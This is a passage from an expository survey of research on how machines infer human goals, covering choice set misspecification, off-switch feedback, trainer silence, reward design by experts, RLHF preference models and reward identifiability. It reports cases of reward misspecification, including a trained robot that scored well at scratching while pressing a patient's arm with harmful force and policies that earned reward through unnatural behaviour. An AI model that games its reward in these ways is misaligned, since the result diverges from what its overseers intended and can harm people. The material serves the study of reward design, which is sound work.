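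The models made the natural inference without any training on the game. With Pia, GPT 5.1 did so on 98% of incomplete instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 on 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.8%. Like the human participants, they gave lower confidence ratings to what they had built from Lisa's incomplete instructions than from Pia's. The researchers had chosen these models partly because their confidence ratings varied with ambiguity in a pilot. They left out Grok 4.1 and a Llama model, whose ratings stayed at the maximum.

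In a second version, the models could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. Asking Lisa before building yields 5 points, whereas following the natural inference with her loses 3.3 on average. With Pia, the inference earns 10 points, and asking first reduces that to 5. The best policy is therefore to ask Lisa whenever something is missing and never to ask Pia. Bila and colleagues found that the models instead either asked questions without regard to who was speaking or kept guessing when they were unsure, although their confidence ratings had distinguished the two speakers.

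## When the learner is wrong about the person's options

Every inference so far compares what a person did with what they could have done, and assumes that the learner knows the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when the learner doesn't know them.

In their example, a shop sells peanuts in an expensive, flashy packet and a cheap, dull packet that holds more. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

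Suppose the dull packet is worth 2 more than the flashy one to a thrifty shopper, and 2 less to a shopper who likes the packaging. If the robot starts out considering both kinds of shopper equally likely and β is 1, seeing the shopper buy the flashy packet raises its belief that they like the packaging from 0.50 to 0.88. The belief should have stayed at 0.50, because a shopper who saw only the flashy packet would have bought it either way. Lowering β would shrink the error, but the robot would also learn less from shoppers who did compare the packets.

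### Sorting the mistakes

Freedman and colleagues call this choice set misspecification. They consider only cases where the learner's assumed set contains what the person did. If the person does something the learner thought impossible, the mistake is obvious, and the learner should fall back on a safe default.

They sort the remaining cases by whether the best option in the two sets combined, judged by the person's true objective, was open to the person, and by whether the learner's assumed set is smaller than the real one, larger, or only partly overlaps with it. For a thrifty shopper, the robot's set is too large, and the best option, the dull packet, was not open to the shopper. Only five of the six combinations can occur, because when the assumed set is smaller than the real one, every option in either set was open to the person, including the best one.

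The researchers simulated all five on four 20-by-20 grids. A robot starts in the top left corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal in the bottom right. Squares contain varying amounts of lava. The goal is always worth 2, and the learner must infer the weights on lava and time from one demonstrated route.

For each grid, they listed every route that would be best under some candidate objective. They then drew random pairs of sets from this list, with one set as the person's real options and the other as the learner's assumption, using 24 pairs for each of the five cases. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route in their real set. The learner formed one belief using the real set and another using the assumed set. Regret here is the reward lost by acting on the second belief instead of the first, so it is negative when the assumed set leads to a better route.

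| Was the best option open to the person? | Assumed set | Learner's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller than the real set | Mostly too high | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger | Mostly too low | −0.04 |
| Yes | Overlapping | Mostly too high | −0.001 |
| No | Larger | Mostly too low | 0.23 |
| No | Overlapping | No clear pattern | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, because the wrong set usually changed the learner's belief too little to change its choice of route. A few cases with very high regret produced the high mean in the last row. The worst had a regret of 24.7, on grids where reaching the goal is worth 2. The highest regret in the row above was 1.6.

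### How the learner comes to believe the opposite

Suppose a person dislikes lava but can show the robot only two routes, one over four cells of lava and one over five. They show the route with four. The learner gives even odds to two objectives, one on which each cell of lava is worth −1 and one on which it is worth +1, and β is 1. Its conclusion depends on which routes it thinks the person could have shown:

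| Lava cells on the routes the learner assumes | Relation to the real set | Belief that the person dislikes lava |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | Correct | 0.73 |
| 4 | Smaller | 0.50 |
| 4, 5, 6 | Larger, adds a worse route | 0.88 |
| 3, 4, 5 | Larger, adds a better route | 0.50 |
| 3, 4 | Overlapping | 0.27 |
| 0, 4 | Overlapping | 0.02 |

In the last two rows, the person seems to have picked the worst route available, so the learner infers that they like lava. The worst cases in the experiment arose the same way. In one, the demonstrated route was the longest on the learner's list and crossed the most lava, so the learner inferred that the person wanted a long route with a lot of lava.

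The person's pick looks like the worst option only if the learner both includes a better option that the person didn't have and leaves out the worse ones they rejected. If the learner's list contains everything the person could do, it includes the rejected options, which make the pick look better, but they may not change the learner's conclusion enough. For example, if the learner assumes routes with 0, 3, 4 and 5 lava cells, it gives a probability of only 0.07 that the person dislikes lava.

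The learner may also get no warning of its mistake. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes methods that let a robot flag human input that its candidate objectives explain poorly. With the assumed set in the last row, the hypothesis that the person likes lava gives their pick a probability of 0.98, so such a check would flag nothing.

### When the errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a wrong choice set does no harm on average. Let R(C, c) be the true reward that the learner earns if it assumes choice set C, sees the person pick c, and acts on what it infers. If the real set is X and the learner assumes Y, then

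regret(X, Y) = R(X, c) − R(Y, c)

When the sets are swapped, the real set is Y and the learner assumes X. If the person would still pick c, the regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c), the original regret with the opposite sign. If every pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version, the two regrets cancel and the expected regret is zero.

In the lava example, a learner that assumes only the four-cell route was open, when the five-cell route was open too, stays at 0.50 when it should have reached 0.73. The opposite mistake can help. If the person had only the four-cell route but the learner thinks they rejected the five-cell one, it reaches 0.73 and happens to be right, even though the person never made that choice.

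The experiment's results for smaller and larger sets with the best option open mirror each other to the last printed digit, probably because the researchers used the same pairs with the roles swapped. They note that the proof applies to confidence as well as regret. Overconfidence and underconfidence should therefore also cancel out for overlapping sets that share the best option, and the overconfidence measured there may be due to chance in a sample of 24.

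The theorem requires the person to pick the same thing from either set, so it doesn't cover the thrifty shopper, who would have bought the dull packet if they had seen it. It also requires errors in both directions to be equally likely. The usual practice in learning from demonstrations errs in only one direction, because it assumes that the person could have shown any trajectory. Even where the theorem applies, it is about the average over many pairs of sets, and a particular owner with a particular robot may still lose a lot.

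### People who consider only routes to the goal

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random choice sets are unrealistic, so they also tested a plausible human bias on a fifth grid. People tend to take "goal" to mean the end of the route, and may therefore consider only routes that finish there. The learner treats the goal as one feature among several, and assumes that the person also considered a route that avoids the lava altogether but never reaches the goal.

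The person demonstrates a long route to the goal that passes through lava. The learner infers that the person rejected the lava-free route, although the person never thought of it. The learner's belief ends up badly wrong and less certain than it should be. Its regret is 0.666, almost three times the average when the learner assumes a set that is too large and includes a better option the person didn't have. The set the learner assumes differs from the person's actual set by a single route. This is only one grid and one pair of sets, so it shows that a small mistake can matter a lot, but not how often it will.

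Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this problem more generally. They constructed small biases in behaviour that make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But they also found assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. When those assumptions hold, improving the model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect.

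Limited planning can also shorten a person's list of options. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone on a grid who looks at most four steps ahead. They walk to a reward at the bottom because the one at the top is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes they considered both will conclude that the top reward isn't much better. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming that people follow the standard exponential model impaired the inference far more than their irrationality did.

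### Underestimating on purpose

A learner that can't know the person's options has to decide whether to err toward assuming too many or too few. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, argue for assuming too few. They were thinking of people with disabilities who control a robot arm by joystick. Such a user may want the arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but the best they can manage is to spill three quarters of it. If the robot assumes that they could have shown it any movement, it learns to spill, because most of the alternatives spill less and the user seems to have rejected them.

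The argument assumes that the person always picks the best option they have. Under the true objective, the pick is then at least as good as everything else in the real choice set, and therefore in any smaller set that contains the pick. So the learner never rules out the true objective, however many of the other options it leaves out. In the worst case, its set contains only the pick, which every objective explains equally well, and the learner learns nothing.

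Assuming the person had options they didn't have is riskier. One of those options may be better under the true objective than what the person chose. A learner that treats people as perfectly rational will then rule out the true objective, and it may become certain of a false one.

The robot can't wait for the user to show it everything they can do, because people demonstrating a task avoid their worst options. Suppose a user can either tilt the cup or turn it upside down, and their β is 5 when rewards are scaled from 0 to 1. After 50 demonstrations, the chance that they have turned it over even once is at most 29%.

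Jonnavittula and Losey's robot therefore generates alternatives that the user could probably have produced. It adds random wobbles to the demonstrated movement, and it works out similar movements that need fewer joystick commands or commands that change less from moment to moment. It then compares the demonstration only with these alternatives. They spill more coffee than the demonstration did, so the robot infers that the user was trying to keep the cup upright. Likewise, the route over four cells of lava looks like an attempt to avoid lava when it is compared with clumsier routes over five and six cells, and the belief that the person wants to avoid lava rises to 0.88.

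The researchers tested this with ten students, who steered a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick. In one task, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle to reach a bin, but the students could control only the position of its hand. In the second task, the students stacked a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's motion. In the third, moving the arm across the table also tilted the coffee cup. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task.

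The robot that used all three kinds of alternative estimated the students' objective more accurately and had lower regret than one that assumed any trajectory was possible. It also did better than one that considered only random wobbles. The students rated it significantly higher in a survey, and one student called it the only method they would trust.

In every task, the researchers made sure that people couldn't show the robot what they wanted, so the study supports the method in that situation but doesn't test what happens when people can. A skilled user who tilts the cup on purpose, to pour out a little coffee, might give the same demonstration as the struggling student, and the robot would tend to correct the tilt. None of the tests involved users with disabilities, and Jonnavittula and Losey say that the settings for generating alternatives need tuning, possibly for each environment.

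*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) also keeps the list of alternatives short by including only actions within a fixed distance of what the person did. But it treats them as actions the person may have meant to take, and looks for a policy that explains them simply.

### Which way to err

Freedman and colleagues recommend the opposite of Jonnavittula and Losey. They suggest that a learner should assume the person has a large set of options, because this assumption slightly helped when the best option was available to the person and makes the disastrous overlapping case less likely.

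The evidence for the benefit is very weak. The mean regret was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.49 across the 24 pairs, so the average could easily be due to chance. A large set is harmless only if the person had the best option; when they didn't, the mean regret was 0.23. This problem can't arise with a set that is truly smaller than the real one, for which the mean regret was 0.04. On regret, then, the experiment gives some support to Jonnavittula and Losey.

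If a short list contains even one option that the person didn't have, it only overlaps with the person's real options instead of being a subset of them, and the learner can come to believe the opposite of the truth. A short list is safe when the learner has good reason to think that the person could have done everything on it. Movements slightly clumsier than the demonstration probably meet that condition. If the learner can only guess what the person could have done, a longer list is at least more likely to include the options the person rejected.

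The guarantee for small sets also depends on people never choosing by mistake. Suppose the person who dislikes lava accidentally took a route over four cells when one over three was available. A learner that knows about the routes with three, four and five cells stays at 0.50, but one that leaves out the five-cell route falls to 0.27, which is worse than learning nothing.

The two papers also differ on confidence. Freedman and colleagues found that smaller sets made the learner overconfident and larger ones made it underconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey proved the reverse for perfectly rational people and found it in simulations of less rational ones. Both results are possible when β is finite. Leaving out an option that the leading objective rates highly makes the person's pick look more typical of that objective, which raises the learner's confidence. But a set that contains only the person's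 pick never changes the learner's uncertainty, so underconfidence seems the more natural result of a small set.

### Controls the person couldn't reach

The learner can make the same mistake about a whole type of feedback. In the off-switch example, the robot crosses lava, which is either very bad or only slightly bad for the person. Suppose the robot assumes that the person is watching with a hand near the switch, but they have left the room, so nobody stops it when it crosses three times. If it counts each crossing as a separate decision not to press, its belief that crossing is very bad drops from 0.50 to 0.14, then to 0.03, and then to 0.004. When the person returns, they have to press the switch five times to bring that belief back above 0.50.

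Pressing the off switch can be equally uninformative if nobody chose to do it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which introduced treating a switch-off as evidence about the objective, points out that a robot should distinguish between being turned off by a person and being turned off by a bolt of lightning.

The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the robot wrongly assumes the switch is out of reach, it learns nothing from an undisturbed crossing, and its estimate stays at 0.50. The first press then shows that the switch was within reach. If the robot instead wrongly assumes the person can reach the switch, no single crossing will expose the error, because a person who can't press the switch behaves exactly like one who doesn't want to.

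Silence raises the same problem when people train a machine with rewards and punishments. A trainer who never punishes has one fewer option than the learner may assume. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, found that in 125 of 227 online training sessions, people usually rewarded correct actions and usually gave no response to incorrect ones. Silence from such a trainer means the action was wrong, while silence from a trainer who mostly punishes mistakes means it was right.

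Suppose a trainer stays silent after 90% of the actions they consider wrong and 10% of those they consider right, and misjudges one action in ten. If the learner starts at even odds, silence should lower its probability that the action was right from 0.5 to 0.18. If the learner assumes the trainer does the reverse, staying silent mostly after actions they consider right, silence raises that probability to 0.82.

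Ignoring silence avoids this error but loses the information that silence carries. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) takes this approach with a small language model that learns from users' reactions. Its latest version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict, and learns nothing from silence, "hmm" or "I guess that'll do". In one test, the first version had treated "I guess that'll do" as full approval.

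Loftin and colleagues' learner instead infers what each trainer means by silence. It first learns the right action in some situations from explicit rewards and punishments. It can then check whether the trainer tends to stay silent after right or wrong actions in those situations, and use that to interpret silence in the others.

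## How people choose specifications in practice

All these inferences, including the inverse reward design of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assume that people tend to pick specifications that serve their goal. Researchers have since watched people trained in reinforcement learning write reward functions, and many of those functions rewarded something other than the task.

### Tuning by trial and error

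Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and corresponded with many of the authors. All eight teams that described how they chose their reward function had tuned it by trial and error.

In 13 of the 19 publications, the function also rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Designers use this technique, called reward shaping, to speed up learning. It can backfire, since a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. It also complicates the inference, because a learner that treats the penalty as evidence about the goal will conclude that the designer dislikes lane changes, when the designer may only have wanted training to go faster.

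### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people an hour to train an agent on a small grid. All of them had researched, used or taken a course on reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. The participants chose the reward function, the learning algorithm and its settings, and could win a $10 bonus if their agent was among the ten best.

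The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added some shaping.

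Booth and colleagues then worked out the best behaviour under each submitted function. That behaviour was right for 25 of the 30 functions when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The researchers had asked for a function that worked in every layout, so 16 of the 30 functions (53%) did not express the task.

Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, since many of the functions worked in some layouts and failed in others. But that method also assumes that designers make random errors, and these designers tended to make the same one. In their comments while working, 83% ranked the four states from worst to best and assigned numbers to match. One participant's numbers show what can go wrong:

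| State of the agent | Function that expresses the goal | Participant's function |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under the participant's function is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. The agent earns 0.3 there whenever it isn't thirsty. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching it before getting thirsty, and it loses 1 for every step it takes back to the water while thirsty and hungry. The participant had ranked the states without considering how the rewards would add up over a whole episode. Only 30% of the participants mentioned accumulation. The people who trained the cartoon dog with treats, who unlike these participants weren't experts, made much the same mistake.

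Suppose a learner knows that the participant tried this layout. Using inverse reward design, it would infer that the participant wanted the agent to stay at the water. If it instead treated the numbers as a ranking, it would correctly identify the best state, but it would also conclude that being thirsty is worse than being hungry, although the goal concerns only hunger.

### A good reward for which algorithm?

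The participants may also have fitted their reward functions too closely to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to test every function each person had tried. They counted a person as overfitting if a rejected function did much better than the submitted one with at least one of the three algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) overfitted by this measure. One of them rejected a function that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

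The measure is rather loose. It doesn't check whether the submitted function was the best one for the person's own algorithm and settings, so it also counts people who simply chose badly. Someone who tried many functions also had more chances to meet the criterion.

Booth and colleagues found stronger evidence in computer experiments. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well an agent did at the real task after training on each. They then lowered the discount factor, which determines how much the agent values later rewards, from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A designer's choice can therefore be nearly the best for one set-up and useless for another. To interpret the choice, a learner would need to know the algorithm and settings the designer used and the environments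 they tried.

All of this comes from one toy task, and an hour is a short time. But trial and error is common outside the study, and 92% of the 24 practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues had used it for their most recent reward function.

### Helping designers choose

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, try to improve the designer's choice of reward function by changing which environments the designer looks at. Their method builds on inverse reward design and also picks the next test environment, choosing the one where the designer's next reward function is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the intended reward. These tend to be environments where the current reward function produces bad behaviour.

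Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution tried the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. They adjusted the weights of six features, such as progress and distance from other vehicles, over four rounds. The researchers compared environments chosen by the method with random ones and with the most crowded ones. The experts' cars broke the fewest of seven rules, which covered things like collisions and leaving the road, when the method chose the environments. Crowded environments helped less, probably because earlier designs had already dealt with crowding.

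The experts designed for the driving they preferred, whereas Ratner and colleagues had shown their participants the right route. That makes the experts' study more realistic but harder to score. Nearly everyone objects to collisions, so a low count of broken rules doesn't show that a car drove as its designer wanted.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, give designers a score instead. Someone watches pairs of video clips and says which clip in each pair is better. The score measures how often a reward function ranks the pairs the same way:

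score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the function rates as ties, and Y is the number that only the person rates as ties. If the function agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs and there are no ties, the score is (12 − 3) / 15, or 0.6.

Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. Everyone saw 15 pairs of clips, an expert's preferences, and the total reward that their current weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw the score. Agents trained on the six participants' reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported a 30% lower workload.

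The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and it depends on very few people. The standard error in the group without the score was also 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one person's function landed the craft nearly every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person in that group had succeeded, the gap would have been much smaller. The score also didn't make the job quick. People who had it still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't.

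The practitioners were trying to match someone else's preferences, whereas a designer working alone would also have to supply the preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), an earlier study of the score, warns that the score can mislead when stated preferences don't reflect what the person really thinks.

Designers can also leave reward design to a language model, as in Eureka. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods of this kind. It also tests 30 design choices separately and finds that only four clearly help, including giving the model a summary of the feedback. No designers took part, so the comparison doesn't show whether these methods help people choose better rewards.

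The study provides further evidence that a reward function can look right and still miss the intended behaviour. Two of the researchers watched clips of the trained robots and rated whether each had done the task and whether it had done it as they expected. Of 67 policies trained for simulated humanoids, nine earned more than 75% of the reward on the benchmark's own function, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped facing backwards earned a similar reward for "walking". In another benchmark, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

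That pressure is hard to see on video. The raters' judgments of whether the task was done correlated strongly with the benchmark scores for simple tabletop tasks (0.78) but weakly for tasks like the scratching (0.36). A language model that revises rewards after watching videos may have the same difficulty.

### Showing or telling

Most people would find it awkward to explain a task with a reward function. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared two more familiar methods, language and demonstration, in an online game. One player, the teacher, could see which objects were worth +1 and which −1. The other, the learner, moved through a grid and collected objects without knowing their values. Objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Some teachers had a simple rule to teach, such as "blue is good", while others had rules that combined several features.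 After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent a chat message or replayed the round while the learner watched.

At the end, the learners had to give the value of all eight kinds of object. In the first experiment, with 416 people, those taught in words did better, and their lead grew as the rules became more complex. People taught by demonstration tended to infer overly simple rules. If most of the objects the teacher collected were triangles, for example, a learner might conclude that all triangles were good and everything else was bad.

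A second experiment, with 568 people, suggests why words worked so well. Half the teachers could see where the good objects were but not the objects' colours or shapes. These teachers had to write things like "the top two on the left are bad", which didn't help in the next round. Their learners did much worse, whereas hiding the features made little difference to teaching by demonstration. Language works best when both people can name the features that matter, so it may work less well with a robot that doesn't represent the world in its owner's terms.

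In that experiment, 75% of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the round. Most teachers simply played well, although their task was to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (2016) found a contrasting result in the grid experiment whose data Milli and Dragan later reused. People who were teaching made an average of 1.38 returns to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 for people who were only doing the task. People evidently change how they demonstrate in some settings, but a learner can't count on them to do so.

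Words can also mislead a learner. In the earlier experiment *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers who used chat immediately named the most valuable objects, pink circles, but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. A learner that took this silence as deliberate, as readers do with the teacher's reference letter in Grice's example, would draw a conclusion the chat teachers hadn't intended.

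### Does the choice of type reveal the goal?

If people choose the type of feedback that works best, these results suggest that a learner could infer from their choice how complicated the goal is. Suppose people with a simple rule use words 50% of the time and people with a complex one use them 80% of the time. Hearing words would then raise the learner's probability that the rule is complex from 0.50 to 0.62.

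Sumers and colleagues' 2023 experiments don't test how people choose between words and demonstrations, because the researchers decided who would use each. The experiments show which works better, but people may still choose the one that is easier or more familiar. The tourist guides in the mushroom game did choose between instructions and descriptions, but the experiment didn't test whether a person's choice reveals what they want.

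A direct test would need real people, whereas Jeon and colleagues used a simulation. Researchers would give people different goals, let them choose freely among several types of feedback, and check whether the type they chose predicted the goal on its own. They would also have to vary how much effort each type took.

### Training people to fit the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often involves learning a reward function from people's choices between two pieces of behaviour. Interpreting those choices requires an assumption about what people compare. When people don't choose as assumed, researchers usually try to improve their model of how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change how people answer.

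The most common assumption is that people prefer the clip with more reward. Another is that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the reward lost by not making the best available moves. Suppose a delivery car loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and earns 50 at its destination, which is ten moves away. One clip shows it driving three moves in the wrong direction and picking up three coins. The other shows it driving three moves towards the destination. The first clip has more reward, 0 compared with −3, but also more regret, because it takes the car further from its destination.

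| Clip | Reward within the clip | Best reward still to come | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction, three coins | 0 | 37 | 3 |
| Towards the destination | −3 | 43 | 0 |

With β at 1, someone who compares the rewards in the clips has a 95% chance of choosing the coins, while someone with the same objective who compares regret has a 95% chance of choosing the other clip. If the learner assumes the wrong comparison, it will treat the person's answer as evidence against their actual objective.

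Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the reward function for a similar driving game, then tried three ways of influencing their answers. Showing each clip's total reward or regret moved people's choices towards the matching model, but a real system couldn't do this because it would already need to know the reward function. Teaching people to calculate reward or regret themselves also worked, in a test with ten people per group. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards comparing reward, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly change how well answers fitted regret.

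Answers that fitted the model better did not always produce a better reward function. Reward functions inferred from people trained to compare regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those from untrained people. But when people were trained to compare the reward in the clips, the inferred functions did worse than those from untrained people, even though the answers fitted the model better. The researchers attribute this to the limits of what such comparisons can reveal about a reward function.

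When people moved to a new game after training, those trained to compare reward continued to do so, but the answers of those trained on regret fitted that model no better than untrained people's did. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating, so they may have been tired. They also had less room to improve, since untrained people's answers already fitted regret better than the reward group's answers fitted reward after training. This seems a good reason to start with a model closer to what people already do, and to use training only for the differences that remain.

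### When the goal is not settled

In most of these studies, the researchers gave participants a goal, so any mismatch between goal and specification was a mistake. Outside a study, people often work out what they want while specifying it. Someone might ask a robot to arrange their books by colour, see the result, and realise they would rather have the books in an order that makes them easy to find. It would be a stretch to say they had wanted this all along and just expressed it badly.

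One reply is that a learner can model changing intentions. Suppose there are two candidate objectives, A and B, and a probability h that the person switches from one to the other between specifications. Before using the next specification, the learner adjusts its belief:

new P(A) = (1 − h) · P(A) + h · (1 − P(A))

Suppose objectives A and B start out equally likely and the person gives four specifications. The first three are each three times as likely under A as under B, and the fourth is three times as likely under B as under A. After all four, a learner that assumes a fixed objective assigns A a probability of 0.90. A learner that allows the objective to change, with h at 0.2, assigns A a probability of 0.47 because it gives more weight to more recent specifications.

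This helps if the person has changed their mind, but it discards good evidence if the fourth specification was a mistake. People can revise a specification without changing their goal. In the hungry-agent study, the goal stayed the same, and half the participants pointed out an error in their own set-up at least once before changing the reward function. A learner might do better by trying to determine whether the person is fixing a mistake or wants something new.

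The formula also allows for switches only between objectives already on the learner's list, but the owner of the books may have switched to one that wasn't on it. It also treats the switch as independent of the robot, although the robot's arrangement by colour changed the owner's mind. A fuller model would have to include how the robot's work affects what the person wants next.

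## What remains ambiguous, and how to act on it

Even if a person chooses every specification well and never changes their mind, a machine may still be unable to determine what they want. Some objectives lead to the same behaviour in every situation, so the machine never needs to tell them apart. Others, like the objectives that differed only in the penalty for lava, lead to the same behaviour only in the situations seen so far, and a new situation can distinguish them. No amount of watching can distinguish some other objectives, because the same behaviour could be a mistake under one and intended under another.

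### Objectives that agree everywhere

If every square in a room becomes worth 10 points more, a robot that has to spend a fixed time there will behave as before, because every route gains the same amount. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when each state has its own reward and tasks never end, two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task if and only if they differ by a constant. If the robot can end the task early, a constant does matter, because a bonus for every step is a reason to keep going, as it was for the pacing dogs.

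Doubling every reward leaves the best route unchanged, but it changes how much of some other reward the person would give up to get them. Amin and colleagues add a reward of known size to each task, which distinguishes the original rewards from the doubled ones.

More objectives agree when rewards can depend on moves between states. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use a known example called potential shaping:

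R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here an action a takes the machine from state s to s′, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Φ is any function that gives each state a number (zero for states that end the task). Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. The total discounted reward of every trajectory from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, so the best behaviour stays the same. A dog trainer does this, if we ignore the discount, by giving a treat for each step toward the house and an equal penalty for each step away.

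Skalse and colleagues also give a test for whether the remaining ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be everything that unlimited data of some type would reveal about a person with reward function R, and let g(R) be what the machine needs to work out, such as the best route. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

For example, a door leads to a left or a right room with equal probability. One objective gives 4 for the left room and 0 for the right, while another gives 2 for each. Going through the door is worth 2 on average under both, so a robot that will only ever use this door can ignore the difference. If a new door leads left nine times in ten, going through it is worth 3.6 on average under the uneven objective and still 2 under the even one. The robot can't determine from the old data which value is right.

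The same test can compare feedback types. In the earlier lava example, neither the off switch nor the route comparison is more informative by this standard, because each can separate objectives that the other can't.

### What more environments can settle

Amin and colleagues study a machine that works for the same person on many tasks and has to learn that person's general concerns. These concerns stay fixed, while each task adds a known reward. For example, a car might get a reward for parallel parking, while its owner also cares about not boxing in the neighbours.

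If the machine can choose the tasks, it can learn quickly. Suppose being in some state is worth 0.3 to the person, and the machine starts with a possible range of −1 to 1. It sets a task in which the person can stay in that state or move to a neutral one worth 0. The person stays, so the value is at least 0. The next task adds a penalty of 0.5 for staying, and the person leaves, so the value is at most 0.5. When the penalty is 0.25, the person stays, so the value is at least 0.25. After ten tasks, the possible range is about 0.002 wide. The machine can run this search for every state at once, so a larger world does not need more tasks.

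Usually the machine can't choose its tasks. In that version, it proposes a behaviour for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than a tolerance ε. The machine acts on the centre of the region of possible objectives, and each mistake lets it cut away the part of the region that the demonstration contradicts. The number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

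where d is the number of weights to learn. With five weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 270 mistakes, however many tasks follow. The guarantee limits mistakes but does not promise that the machine will find the objective. If the same task comes up every day, the machine can copy one demonstration forever and learn nothing else.

All of this assumes the person's demonstrations are optimal. If the person in the example leaves by accident in the opening task, the machine searches only between −1 and 0. Every later answer pushes its estimate up toward 0, but the estimate never reaches 0.3.

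### Goals against errors

Once people can make mistakes, the machine has to infer how they turn goals into actions as well as what their goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that turns a goal into behaviour a planner. They prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects the two. Take a person who always walks around lava:

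| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| To avoid lava | They pick the best route |
| To walk through lava | They pick the worst route |
| Nothing in particular | They go around lava whatever they want |
| To make exactly the movements they make | They pick the best movement |

All four explanations fit everything the person does, in every environment, so further tasks don't help.

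The general choice formula has the same problem if β can be negative, because reversing the signs of both β and the rewards leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose continuing across the lava is worth either −2 or +2 to the person, with even odds, and the learner is 95% sure that the person's β is 1 rather than −1. After one press of the off switch, the learner's probability that the person dislikes the crossing rises to 0.84. With more presses it approaches a limit of 0.95, the learner's initial confidence that β is 1, because someone with a β of −1 who wants to cross would press just as often.

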